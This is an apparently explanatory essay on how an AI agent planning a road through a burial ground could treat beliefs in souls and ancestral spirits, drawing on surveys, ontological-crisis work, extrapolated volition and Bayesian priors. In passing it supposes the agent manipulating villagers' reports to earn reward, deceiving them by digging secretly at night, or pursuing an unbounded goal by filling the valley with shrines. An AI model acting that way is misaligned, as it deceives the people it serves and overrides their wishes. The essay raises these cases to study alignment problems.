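# Should an AI give weight to the possibility that souls or spirits exist?

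## What the question asks and who believes in souls and spirits

Many people's values concern things whose existence other people dispute. One person wants her soul to reach heaven. Another makes offerings so that his dead grandparents will keep protecting the family. A village may leave a grove uncut because its people believe a spirit lives there. AI systems now plan and carry out tasks for people, and some of these tasks involve such beliefs, so designers must decide how a system should treat them. It could treat a belief as an error, assign a probability to its being true, or respect it because a person holds it, without judging whether it is true.

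The choice between these is partly a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, which on some accounts must include religious values. It is also a question for a much older part of philosophy, about how to act without knowing what exists.

### A road and a burial ground

In a hypothetical case, a regional government wants a road between two towns and gives the planning to an AI agent, a system that can compare routes, order surveys and award contracts with little supervision. The straight route is cheap but runs through an old burial ground. The other route goes around a hill and costs more. Everyone agrees that the burial ground contains bones, but the people of the nearby village also believe that their ancestors themselves are present there, know what happens to the ground, and would suffer if machines dug through it. Most of the officials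 who ordered the road do not believe this.

An AI's principals are the people or groups it acts for. The agent here has more than one, since the government acts for the whole region and the villagers live in it. Its principals also differ in their ontology, their account of what kinds of things exist. The villagers' ontology includes ancestors who live on in the ground, but the officials' does not.

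Much of the case for the detour doesn't depend on that difference. Suppose the villagers are wrong and the ground holds only bones and soil. They would still grieve over the road, lose the place where they hold their rites, and have good reason to trust the government less. Any planner who counts the welfare of living people has to count these losses in full, even one who is certain that the dead are gone. These losses alone may justify the detour.

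Another reason does not depend on the ancestors having survived death. Many people who expect nothing after death still carry out a dead parent's wishes, and think they owe this to the person who once lived. If the villagers' great-grandparents asked to lie undisturbed, a planner could honour the request without supposing that they still exist.

The remaining dispute is whether the agent owes anything to the ancestors as beings who exist now and whom the road would hurt. A variant of the case isolates this question. Suppose the last villager has died, no record survives of what the people in the graves wanted, and the site has no interest for archaeologists. If the agent still has a reason to go round the hill, that reason concerns the ancestors themselves. The living villagers would probably say that harm to the ancestors was their objection all along. An agent that counted only the villagers'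 distress could in principle meet the objection by persuading them that the ancestors no longer exist, but they would hardly regard that as a solution.

### Three meanings of "give weight"

The phrase "give weight" has at least three meanings, so two people can both say that the agent should give weight to the ancestors and still disagree about the road.

It can mean that the agent should assign the ancestors' existence a credence above zero. A credence is a degree of belief, treated as a probability, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). This is a weak requirement and applies only to the agent's beliefs. An agent with a tiny credence in the ancestors' existence meets it and may still build the straight road every time.

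It can mean, more strongly, that the credence should be able to change what the agent does. The usual way to connect credence and action is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding up the results. An agent that reasons this way may take the detour while thinking that the ancestors probably do not exist, if the harm to them would be grave enough if they do. But the credence will often make no difference. If the villagers' grief already justifies the detour, the possible harm to the ancestors only adds a reason for a choice the agent would have made anyway.

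Or it can mean that the agent should respect the villagers' belief whether or not it is true. A host who keeps pork out of a Muslim guest's dinner defers to the guest on a matter that is the guest's to decide, without first estimating the probability that God forbade pork. An agent could treat the burial ground similarly and give the village a strong say over the route, even if it assigned zero probability to the existence of the ancestors' spirits.

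These attitudes can conflict. An agent that acted on its own credences might reroute a road for the sake of a river spirit that nobody in the district believes in, against the wishes of everyone who lives there. It would be giving weight to a spirit without respecting anyone's beliefs. Letting a credence change a choice is the contentious proposal of the three because the agent's own opinion about the supernatural then helps decide where the road goes.

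### Five claims under two words

"Souls or spirits" needs the same treatment. A soul is an immaterial part or aspect of a person, often held to survive death. A spirit is a non-bodily agent other than a living person's soul, such as an ancestor, a ghost or the guardian of a place. At least five separate claims shelter under these two words:

- a person's mind is at least partly immaterial;
- people survive death in some form;
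- dead ancestors know about the living and respond to them;
- places such as rivers, groves and mountains have spirits of their own;
- there is a God who judges people, and rewards or punishes them.

These claims mostly do not imply one another. A mind could be immaterial and still end when the body dies. A person could survive death without an immaterial mind, if God rebuilt the body at a resurrection. River spirits could exist even if no human survives death.

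The dead cannot respond to the living unless they have survived death. A claim cannot be more probable than something it implies, so a consistent agent's credence in responsive ancestors can be no higher than its credence in survival. The villagers make a narrower claim still, that the ancestors dwell in this particular ground and would mind this particular road. An agent that applies its credence in "the supernatural" directly to the burial ground skips several steps, each of which can only lower that credence or leave it unchanged.

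The claims also matter to different decisions. The claim that minds are immaterial is not by itself a reason to move a road. If places have spirits, that could affect decisions about dams and mines even where nobody is buried. The existence of a God who judges people would matter mainly to how they should live, and this is the claim that brings infinite rewards into the argument.

### How many people believe which claim

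The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 50,000 adults in 36 countries about several of these claims, mostly in the first half of 2024. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World*. Interviewers in Tunisia left out most of the questions on spirits and the afterlife, so the medians come from 35 countries. In the median country, 64% of adults think there is definitely or probably life after death (ranging from 38% in Sweden to 85% in Indonesia). A median of 56% believe that parts of nature, like mountains, rivers or trees, can have spirits or spiritual energies (from 28% in Israel to 87% in Ghana), and a median of 38% believe that the spirits of ancestors can help or harm them (from 18% in Malaysia to 79% in South Africa).

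The claims come apart among real populations much as they do in logic. These are the figures that Evans and colleagues give for seven of the countries, as percentages of adults:

| | Life after death | Spirits in nature | Ancestors can help or harm | God |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 74 | 87 | 72 | 99 |
| India | 43 | 79 | 55 | 97 |
| Indonesia | 85 | 57 | 31 | 100 |
| Kenya | 80 | 44 | 63 | 100 |
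| Sweden | 38 | 32 | 20 | 33 |
| Turkey | 84 | 65 | 21 | 96 |
| United States | 70 | 48 | 36 | 78 |
| Median of 35 countries | 64 | 56 | 38 | 83 |

Most people in Turkey expect a life after death, but few think the dead intervene in this one. Beliefs can differ as much within a country as between countries. In Bangladesh, 47% of Hindus believe that ancestral spirits can help or harm them, compared with 17% of Muslims. A planner who knew only that a region was "religious" would therefore know very little about how its people regard a burial ground.

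More Indians believe in ancestors who help or harm (55%) than in life after death (43%), although an ancestor who acts on the living must presumably have survived in some form. The same is true of South Africans. The interviewers did not define "life after death", and some of the 48% of Indians who believe in reincarnation may not have counted it as an afterlife. Other people may hold inconsistent beliefs. Either way, an agent that adopted these percentages as its own credences would break the rule that a claim is never more probable than what it implies.

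The 64% figure is a median that counts each country once, whatever its population, so it doesn't estimate the share of humanity that believes in an afterlife. The phrase "spirits or spiritual energies" is also loose, so someone who senses an energy in a forest can answer yes without claiming that spirits exist as agents that could want something or suffer harm.

The survey gives little evidence that these beliefs are dying out. People in richer countries tend to regard religion as less important, but Evans and colleagues find a much weaker link between national income and belief in the power of ancestors. In the United Kingdom, 64% of adults under 35 believe in life after death, compared with 43% of those aged 50 and over. The link with education varies by country. Better-educated adults are more likely than others to believe in an afterlife in eight countries, mostly Latin American, and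 less likely in three (the United States, the Netherlands and Israel), while the rest show no clear pattern.

Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) report in *Religious and spiritual beliefs* that 86% of American adults believe people have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. 67% believe in a heaven that eternally rewards people who have led good lives, and 55% believe in a hell that eternally punishes the unrepentant. Americans are more than twice as likely to believe in souls as in ancestors who help or harm the living. The answers about God also show that believers differ in how certain they are, which is the kind of difference a credence is meant to express. While 83% believe in God or a universal spirit, only 54% do so with absolute certainty, so roughly three in ten believe with some doubt.

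Religious labels are an unreliable guide to who believes in souls or spirits. Smith and colleagues found that a third of American atheists believe in a human soul, though only 5% believe in heaven. Among adults without a religion, 81% in South Africa believe that ancestral spirits can help or harm them, and 80% in Chile believe that parts of nature can have spirits, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs*, which covers 22 countries. An AI system would often be wrong to assume that a user who put "no religion" on a form had no stake in a burial ground.

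### What philosophers think

Academic philosophers lean the other way, at least on God. In autumn 2020, researchers invited 7,685 of them to complete a survey on philosophical disputes, and 1,785 did. Of those who answered the question on God, 66.9% accepted or leaned toward atheism and 18.9% theism. They were more evenly divided about the mind. Physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, was accepted or leaned toward by 51.9%, while 32.1% rejected it or leaned against it.

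That 32.1% is the share of philosophers who favour non-physicalism about the mind, and they need not believe in souls. On a more detailed question about consciousness, which about a thousand philosophers answered, 22.0% favoured dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical, and 7.5% favoured panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of consciousness. A philosopher can hold either view and still expect her mind to stop when her brain does. Non-physicalism supports the first of the five claims only loosely, since many of its defenders mean that a brain has non-physical properties, not that there is a separate thing that could leave it.

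How much an agent should rely on these numbers is debatable. The researchers who ran the questionnaire wrote that it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and declined to present their results as a guide to it. About 70% of the respondents to another question thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. A philosopher who holds that view can reject theism without calling theists irrational.

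The respondents are also a narrow group for this purpose. Outside six English-speaking countries, the researchers invited only philosophers who publish in English, and they acknowledge including no questions from non-Western traditions. More than a thousand respondents worked in the United States but only six in South Africa, where nearly four adults in five believe that their ancestors can help or harm them. None of the hundred questions concerned ancestors or the spirits of places, so the questionnaire provides no expert opinion on the claim that matters most for the burial ground.

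## What to do with a value whose object may not exist

Suppose the villagers tell the agent planning the road that they want their ancestors to be at peace. The agent uses whatever model of the world best predicts landslides, traffic and the villagers' own reactions, and that model may contain no ancestors. It has then been told to protect something it cannot measure. A planner who grew up in the village would hardly notice this problem, because he shares his neighbours' beliefs. An AI takes its goals from people but can end up with a different ontology, so its goals may refer to things that its ontology leaves out.

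### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the general difficulty. It treats a person as an agent with a model of the world and a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Most variables in the model are latent, meaning the person infers them without observing them directly. She infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches her eyes. Her values mostly concern these inferred things. She may want someone who went missing ten years ago to have had a happy life, although she will never find out.

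People care about the real state of the things they value, not just their own impression of it. In Wentworth's example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with only believing that they are. So an AI that calmed the villagers with a false story about the route would fail them. But the happiness of ghosts has a meaning only within a model that contains ghosts. If the world contains none, it is unclear what would fulfill the wish. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem: which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what does "correspond" mean? To the person, he explains, the variables feel like pointers to real objects, whether or not those objects exist.

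Many variables do have counterparts. Trees form a pattern that an alien with very different concepts could also recognise, since studying one tree helps to predict others. Wentworth thinks ghosts probably have no counterpart. The villagers would say their ancestors exist, and the pointers problem doesn't settle who is right. But an AI that doubts the ancestors exist still has to choose which model to plan with. If it uses the villagers' model, it takes over any errors in that model, including errors about what makes a hillside collapse. If it uses its own, the villagers' wish may refer to nothing.

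Training on human writing removes only part of the difficulty for a language model. The model acquires a detailed concept of an ancestral spirit, much as it does of a unicorn, and can predict what the villagers would say their ancestors want. But this training doesn't establish whether moving the road would make a difference to any ancestor.

One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that any of this matters for alignment. The commenter argued that if people and their AI both spend effort on things that do not exist, they will waste some time and energy, but the AI will do no more harm than people already do. This is fairly convincing for the burial ground, where the waste would be the cost of a longer road. It is also convincing for an AI that only imitates what people do, which Wentworth exempts from the pointers problem.

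This argument is less convincing for an AI that looks for new and better ways to reach a goal. The villagers' devotion is limited because they get tired, want other things too, and have customs about how much is enough. An agent with the goal of making the ancestors as happy as possible has no such limits unless someone supplies them. It might close the whole valley to the living or fill it with shrines. The villagers' past behaviour would not show whether this was what they meant, since many different ideas of what pleases ancestors fit the same few customs. And if no ancestors exist, no result could show the agent that it had guessed wrong. The people who would pay for the shrines also might not share the villagers' belief.

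### Ontological crises

A similar mismatch can arise inside a single agent when it learns something. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when its goals refer to things that its improved ontology does not contain. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Its builders then give it a quantum ontology in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so it is no longer obvious how the agent should rate anything. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. Its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes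 when it receives something else.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. An agent that earned reward whenever the villagers reported that their ancestors were at peace would have a motive to influence the reports.

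De Blanc proposes to translate the goal instead. The utility function *U* rates only the states of the old ontology, *O*₀, so he looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new ontology, *O*₁, to a probability distribution over the states of *O*₀. The agent can then rate a new state by its expected utility under that distribution.

To choose φ, he considers simple models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. De Blanc wants each model to be able to simulate the other. If a new state is translated into the old ontology, the old model is used to predict what an action will do, and the prediction is translated back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar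 observations. A program that ignores the states' names measures the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and adjusts the maps to reduce the total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map that the program found in ten runs was, in rounded figures:

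| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

So the agent should still go to the right end, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large ontologies. The corridor is also an easy case, because the longer corridor still has a right end. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, criticizes writers on the subject more generally for tending to choose examples where it is moderately obvious what people would want.

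In de Blanc's quantum example, the atoms that the goal refers to may disappear from the ontology, but he tries his method only on the corridor. The method also gives an answer for a very small version of the burial ground. In the old model, either the ground is intact and the ancestors are at peace, or the ground is dug up and the ancestors suffer. The new model has the same two states of the ground but no ancestors. Digging has the same effect in both models and the agent sees the same grass or bare soil, so the two have the same structure and φ pairs their states. The agent keeps protecting the ground, even though its new ontology contains no one who benefits.

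In the old model, a villager's silent prayer comforts the ancestors. If, in the new model, the world is in exactly the same state whether or not she has prayed, the map can give that state only one value, so the prayer becomes worthless. A purely structural translation can preserve a value whose object has disappeared, but only if the value was tied to a difference that the new model still contains.

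### When nearly every value depends on the ancestors

Writers on ontological crises disagree about whether losing a religious belief is one. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, treats a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks it is a mild case at most. He argues that a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter is hardly different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero, and that both are far from a world of particles. A reader of Dai's essay replied that it is much harder to deal with a thing that turns out not to be real than with one that turns out not to be fundamental. A value that concerns tables can in principle refer to arrangements of atoms instead, but a value that concerns ancestral spirits has no such replacement if there are no spirits.

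Both can be right, because a small change in an ontology may have a large effect on someone's values. The size of the effect depends on how much of what the believer valued depended on the thing she no longer believes in.

One objection to calling the ghost example a crisis is that the value can be conditional. A person can want ghosts to be happy if they exist, while believing that they do not, without contradicting herself. Learning that ghosts do not exist would not change this value.

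The objection works as long as the conditional value is one among many. A harder case came up in reply. Imagine a belief system that justifies nearly everything by the happiness of ancestors who are still around to be happy or sad. A woman who lives by it keeps her promises, feeds strangers and tends the graves, and gives the same reason each time. If she concludes that the ancestors are gone, her conditional value is still perfectly well defined, but it no longer recommends anything, and she still has to decide how to live. The reply listed four things she might do:

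- give up the values that she had justified by the ancestors and pursue the few that she had not;
- value all the same things without the ancestors as the reason;
- value all the same things under a more abstract idea of "making the ancestors happy" that does not need them to be literally present;
- value mostly the same things, but change those where the belief had distorted her view of what matters.

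An agent might have to guess which of these the villagers would choose if they lost their belief in the ancestors, and the road's route could depend on that guess. If they gave up the values that rested on the ancestors, the burial ground would become ordinary land, and the cheap straight route would be the better choice unless there were some other reason against it.

Keeping the value without the reason would protect the ground, at least at first. But the villagers would have lost their way of applying the rule "do not disturb the graves" to new cases. If engineers had asked to move the bones to another site with the proper rites, the villagers would once have considered what the ancestors would mind. With only the rule to go on, they would have no answer, or a stricter one than they would have given before.

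On the more abstract reading, making the ancestors happy might come to mean honouring their memory or doing what they wanted in life. That is a reason for the detour if the great-grandparents asked to lie undisturbed. If they didn't, a careful reburial and a monument might do as well, and the road could go straight.

The villagers would revise each value separately, and the results could differ. They might keep caring for the graves because they decide it had been good all along, but drop a rule that bars one family from the burial ground because an ancestor once cursed them. To predict the results, the agent would need to know which values the belief had only supported and which it had distorted. The villagers themselves may not know this until they try to revise them.

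Neither the old values nor a formula for matching two models determines which of these responses to choose. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their ontology changes. Others in the discussion of Wentworth's post went further and argued that an AI should handle such cases in the way people would endorse on reflection, since people also have preferences about what to do when something they value turns out not to exist.

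### Correction

In the discussion so far, the believer herself has changed her mind. The villagers still hold their belief, so the agent has to decide what to do while it disagrees with them. One policy is to treat their belief as an error and act on what they would want if they didn't hold it.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which suggests a first goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more", thought faster and were more the people we wish to be, and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky explains the first condition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if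 he had known.

On this view, the villagers' request for the detour is like Fred's request for box A. Better-informed villagers might accept the straight road if there are no ancestors in the ground, and better-informed officials would want the detour if there are. The procedure therefore does not assume that the villagers are wrong, and people of opposed faiths could agree to it. Yudkowsky imagines Islamist programmers who accept it because they expect everyone who knows more to become a Muslim, though he adds that he would not want them to find out that we all end up as atheists. He also expects shared knowledge to remove many conflicts, because people often disagree only about facts.

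A person can correct a belief and still keep some of the values that came with it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. He later realises that such beings are a myth, and his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger anyway.

Correction requires knowledge, and the agent has only a credence. Anyone can check box B by opening it, but digging up the burial ground would not show whether the ancestors are there. If the agent thinks the ancestors improbable and plans as if the villagers already knew they were absent, it replaces the villagers' opinion with its own. Yudkowsky warns against doing this between friends. He writes that nobody should extrapolate beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. He thinks a superintelligence needs different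 precautions. But an AI that plans roads has no better access to the dead than the officials have, so the rule for friends seems right for it. Under that rule, the matter is settled if the villagers have heard the officials' case and rejected it.

More knowledge can also change people so much that it is unclear whose wishes the AI is following. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Villagers who learned enough to stop believing in ancestral spirits might also lose interest in the village, and the actual villagers could reasonably refuse to let such people speak for them. Yudkowsky allows for that refusal by saying that the AI should take into account how people want to be extrapolated. If it finds that they do not want a machine without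 an immortal soul to predict them, the attempt should end harmlessly.

### Translation

An AI can translate the value by finding something in its own ontology to stand in for the value's object, without trying to change the belief that the object exists. In an example from discussions of alignment, an eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat wants to know whether animals have souls. A modern listener who doubts that anything has a soul could dispute his use of the word, or she could guess that he wants to know whether animals can suffer in a way that matters morally, and answer yes.

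In the burial ground case, "the ancestors are at peace" might stand for intact ground, the villagers' peace of mind, the bond between generations, or respect for the wishes people had while they were alive. Villagers and officials agree that all of these exist, so a government can defend a decision based on them to both groups. An agent with zero credence in spirits can also give them weight.

The counterparts can lead to different decisions, however, and someone has to choose among them. If peace of mind is the counterpart, the agent could satisfy it by digging secretly at night and putting back the turf, which is the kind of deception the ghost example was meant to exclude. Using intact ground as the counterpart rules that out but gives no weight to prayer. A counterpart may also be little clearer than the original. Someone who replaces "soul" with "capacity to suffer" still has to explain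 what suffering is and which beings can suffer.

The villagers said that the road would hurt their ancestors, but the agent has answered a different complaint. In the variant with no villagers or records left, most of the counterparts disappear, and the remaining one, intact ground, is hard to care about for its own sake. If the ancestors do exist, an agent that translates the concern will harm them without having considered them.

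### Hedging

Hedging keeps the villagers' value but makes it conditional, so the ancestors' happiness matters if the ancestors exist. The agent doesn't have to accept the belief or find a substitute, but it does have to judge how good each outcome would be under each hypothesis about what exists. De Blanc anticipated a similar arrangement, in which an agent has a probability distribution over many ontologies and its programmers translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. A reviewer of Wentworth's post similarly proposed giving each hypothesis a map to one fixed basic ontology in which the values are defined.

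The agent can choose a route without deciding how happy the ancestors are in a world without ancestors. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the ancestors exist and would mind the road. Let *u* be the value of leaving them undisturbed, *d* the value of disturbing them, and *k* whatever number the agent assigns to this part of its values otherwise. Then, as far as the ancestors are concerned, the expected value of the detour is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*k*, and that of the straight road is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*k*. The difference is *p*(*u* − *d*), which doesn't depend on *k* because the choice of route can't affect whether the ancestors exist. So the objection that a conditional value produces no crisis is correct for a single value of this kind.

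The agent needs *u* and *d*, and it gets almost all its information about them from the villagers. If it doubts their word that the ancestors exist, it should presumably also doubt their account of what the ancestors want. Perhaps the dead would gladly give up their rest for a road that took their descendants to a hospital. A cautious agent would have to spread its credence over many such possibilities, some of which favour the straight route.

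The villagers may also object to hedging because it gives their ancestors weight in proportion to the AI's credence that they exist as spirits, which may be close to zero. How large that credence should be is a separate problem, and so is whether the AI's own credence is the right one to use.

Hedging also fails the woman whose values nearly all rest on the ancestors. If they do not exist, almost every option has the same value *k* for her, so an agent acting on her behalf would have almost no basis for choosing. It would need one of the four responses for that hypothesis, and so would have to translate after all. Hedging and translation can be combined, since they apply to different hypotheses. The agent can take the villagers at their word on the hypothesis that the ancestors exist, and protect the other things the belief was protecting on the hypothesis that they don't. Correction is harder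 to combine with hedging, because an agent that has removed the belief as an error has no hypothesis left on which the ancestors could be hurt.

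## Putting a probability on souls and spirits

An agent that hedges over the burial ground needs a number for *p*, its credence that the ancestors exist and would mind the road. If *p* is zero, the agent gives the ancestors no weight, whatever the villagers say about them. If *p* is above zero, its size may decide the route, so the agent needs a way to estimate it.

### Can the credence be zero?

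Bayesians use Bayes' theorem to revise their credences. Many of them hold that a rational agent never gives a credence of zero to anything possible, a requirement called regularity. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a version of it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gave this a probability of zero would not change their mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

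Bayes' theorem shows how this happens. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is new evidence, the agent's credence in *H* after learning *E* should be

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Here P(*H*) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the prior is zero, the right-hand side is zero, however well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Suppose a villager dreams that her dead grandmother shows her where to find a lost well, and road engineers dig there and find it. Suppose also that this is a thousand times as probable if ancestral spirits exist as if they don't. No number of such finds would move an agent with a prior of zero, but an agent with a prior of one in a million would put the odds that the spirits exist at about one to a thousand after the first find and about even after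 the second.

This result depends on the usual definition of a conditional probability as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. Tang notes in *Regularity Reformulated* that if we treat conditional probabilities as basic instead, as the philosopher Alan Hájek does, even a credence of 1 can later fall.

Supporters of regularity also argue that certainty requires evidence that nothing could overturn, and that nobody has such evidence against a claim that might be true. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) sets out a further argument, based on betting. An agent with zero credence in a claim is allowed by its own standards to give away a bet that pays the holder £1 if the claim is true. The agent could then lose £1 and cannot gain anything.

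Tang collects several counterexamples. People are arguably rational to be certain that they exist, although they might never have been born. An omniscient God would be certain of every truth, and it would be strange to call God irrational for that. An infinitely fine dart thrown at random at a board hits some point, although the board has so many points that each has probability zero of being hit. Some philosophers respond by giving each point an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* argues that this creates a new problem, because merely moving or rotating a set of outcomes can then change its probability.

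These cases cast doubt on regularity as a law for every claim, but they do little to justify assigning zero probability to the ancestors' existence. Nobody knows that the ancestors are absent as directly as she knows that she herself exists. The claim that some ancestors exist is also too general to resemble a single point on the board, though a story that specified every detail about them exactly might resemble one.

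A more serious difficulty is that "possible" has several meanings. If it means logically possible, as early defenders of regularity intended, the agent must not assign zero, because the idea of an ancestral spirit involves no contradiction. If it means metaphysically possible, a physicalist who thinks that no mind could exist without matter might claim an exemption. Other versions of regularity treat a claim as possible if the agent's knowledge or beliefs leave it open, so an agent that firmly believes there are no ancestral spirits may assign them zero. Tang objects that these versions are too lenient, because they would allow anyone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE to be certain of it on evidence that is far from conclusive. The same objection applies to an AI whose training happened to leave it with a firm disbelief in spirits.

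So there is a good case for a credence above zero, though even one in a trillion trillion would satisfy regularity.

### Where a prior could come from

If an agent treats all possibilities as equally likely, the probability it gives to ancestral spirits depends on how it lists the possibilities, which the rule doesn't determine. If the list is only that the spirits exist or that they don't, their existence gets one half, but if it is contented spirits, angry spirits and no spirits, their existence gets two thirds.

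A more developed proposal gives simpler hypotheses higher priors. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this exact in the 1960s with a method now called Solomonoff induction. It writes the agent's observations as a string of zeros and ones, and treats each hypothesis as a computer program that could print that string. A program *q* that is |*q*| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|*q*|), so every additional bit halves it. The prior probability of seeing a string *x* is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with *x*:

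M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*q*|)

As observations arrive, the agent discards the programs that printed something else and predicts with the rest, in proportion to their weights.

A hypothesis that is short in English can be long when written as a program. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* (2007) illustrates this with the explanation "a witch did it". People find it simple because they already know how to imagine another mind, but a program would have to spell out everything a mind does. For the same reason, he argues, Thor is a more complicated explanation of lightning than the equations of electromagnetism.

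Solomonoff's method gives longer programs less weight, whether the minds they describe are material or immaterial. Suppose one program predicts a woman's behaviour from the physics of her brain, and another adds a soul that takes 20 more bits to describe and changes none of the predictions. The second program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first, and no observation can make up the difference. If the soul helped to predict what she does next, the better predictions could make up for the extra code. An ancestor's spirit might also take less extra code than a wholly new kind of spirit, because a program that models living people already contains much of the code for a dead person who still thinks.

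The number of extra bits depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for "soul" would need almost none. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters when there is a lot of data, but it may make up most of the bit count for a single claim with little data.

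Another objection is that the method assumes a computable world. If souls make choices that no program could generate, then no program on Solomonoff's list describes them, and his prior gives this hypothesis zero probability. That breaks the regularity rule for a view that some religious people hold. Defenders reply that some program matches any finite record of such choices, and that in the long run the method will predict about as well as any computable rival. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is prediction, but the villagers are asking whether there is someone in the ground who can suffer, and two programs can print the same observations while only one of them contains such a person. Also, no computer can calculate M exactly, so a real AI could at best approximate it.

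Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, measures simplicity differently and gets a result more favourable to God's existence. In *The Existence of God* (second edition, 2004), he counts a hypothesis as simple if it postulates few things, few kinds of things and few properties. God is one person with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom. Swinburne argues that unlimited power is simpler than limited power, because any particular limit would need an explanation. He compares this with physicists who assumed that light travels infinitely fast until they had evidence of a particular speed. He thinks that this simplicity gives theism a higher prior probability than its rivals, and that the order of the universe, the existence of conscious beings and religious experience together make it more probable than not.

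J. L. Mackie objected in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that every person we know acts through a body. A mind that carries out its intentions directly, without any mechanism, is therefore a large departure from experience, even if it can be described in a few words. Richard Dawkins argued in *The God Delusion* (2006) that a being able to monitor and control every particle in the universe could not be simple. Swinburne answers that God has no parts, and that a simple being can know a great many things. He judges simplicity by the description of God, while his critics judge it by the work God would have to do. Solomonoff's method cannot decide between them, because no computer program could match an omniscient being's knowledge. Such a being would know which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out for all cases.

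Even if Swinburne is right, his argument gives little direct support to the existence of ancestor spirits. An ancestor spirit knows some things and not others and has particular tastes, and Swinburne counts such arbitrary limits against a hypothesis. He uses the same reasoning against belief in many gods. Theism could still support the existence of ancestor spirits indirectly, since a God who wanted people to survive death could make that happen.

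### Evidence about survival

Priors matter less when there is strong evidence. The main evidence against survival after death is that minds depend on brains. Anaesthetics remove consciousness, strokes can take away speech, and dementia erodes memory and character. In a discussion of his work with Yonatan Fishman, quoted in *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10*, Keith Augustine illustrates the case with two office trays, one for evidence that minds require brains and one for evidence that they do not.

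Believers in a soul have long replied that it uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano. A broken piano spoils the music without hurting the pianist. Bayes' theorem puts a price on this reply. Let *I* be the hypothesis that minds can exist without brains, *A* the piano theory, and *E* the finding that brain damage impairs the mind. Then

P(*E* | *I*) = P(*E* | *I* and *A*) × P(*A* | *I*) + P(*E* | *I* and not *A*) × P(not *A* | *I*)

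If the piano theory predicts the damage as well as physicalism does, and the damage would be very surprising otherwise, the total is roughly P(*A* | *I*). So an agent that would have given the piano theory a probability of one in ten given *I*, before knowing anything about brain damage, should cut the odds of *I* to about a tenth of their previous value. It should make this cut only once, because further studies of the same kind, even a thousand of them, fit both theories equally well and don't change the odds again. The number of items in Augustine's first tray therefore matters less than one might expect.

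Memory is harder for the piano theory to explain. If damage to part of the brain can make a woman forget her children, it is unclear how she could remember them after losing the whole brain. The villagers' belief faces the same problem, because their ancestors have to remember the village. Bodily resurrection avoids it, since God could restore the memories with the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to think that the reasonableness of believing in an afterlife depends on the reasonableness of one's wider metaphysical convictions.

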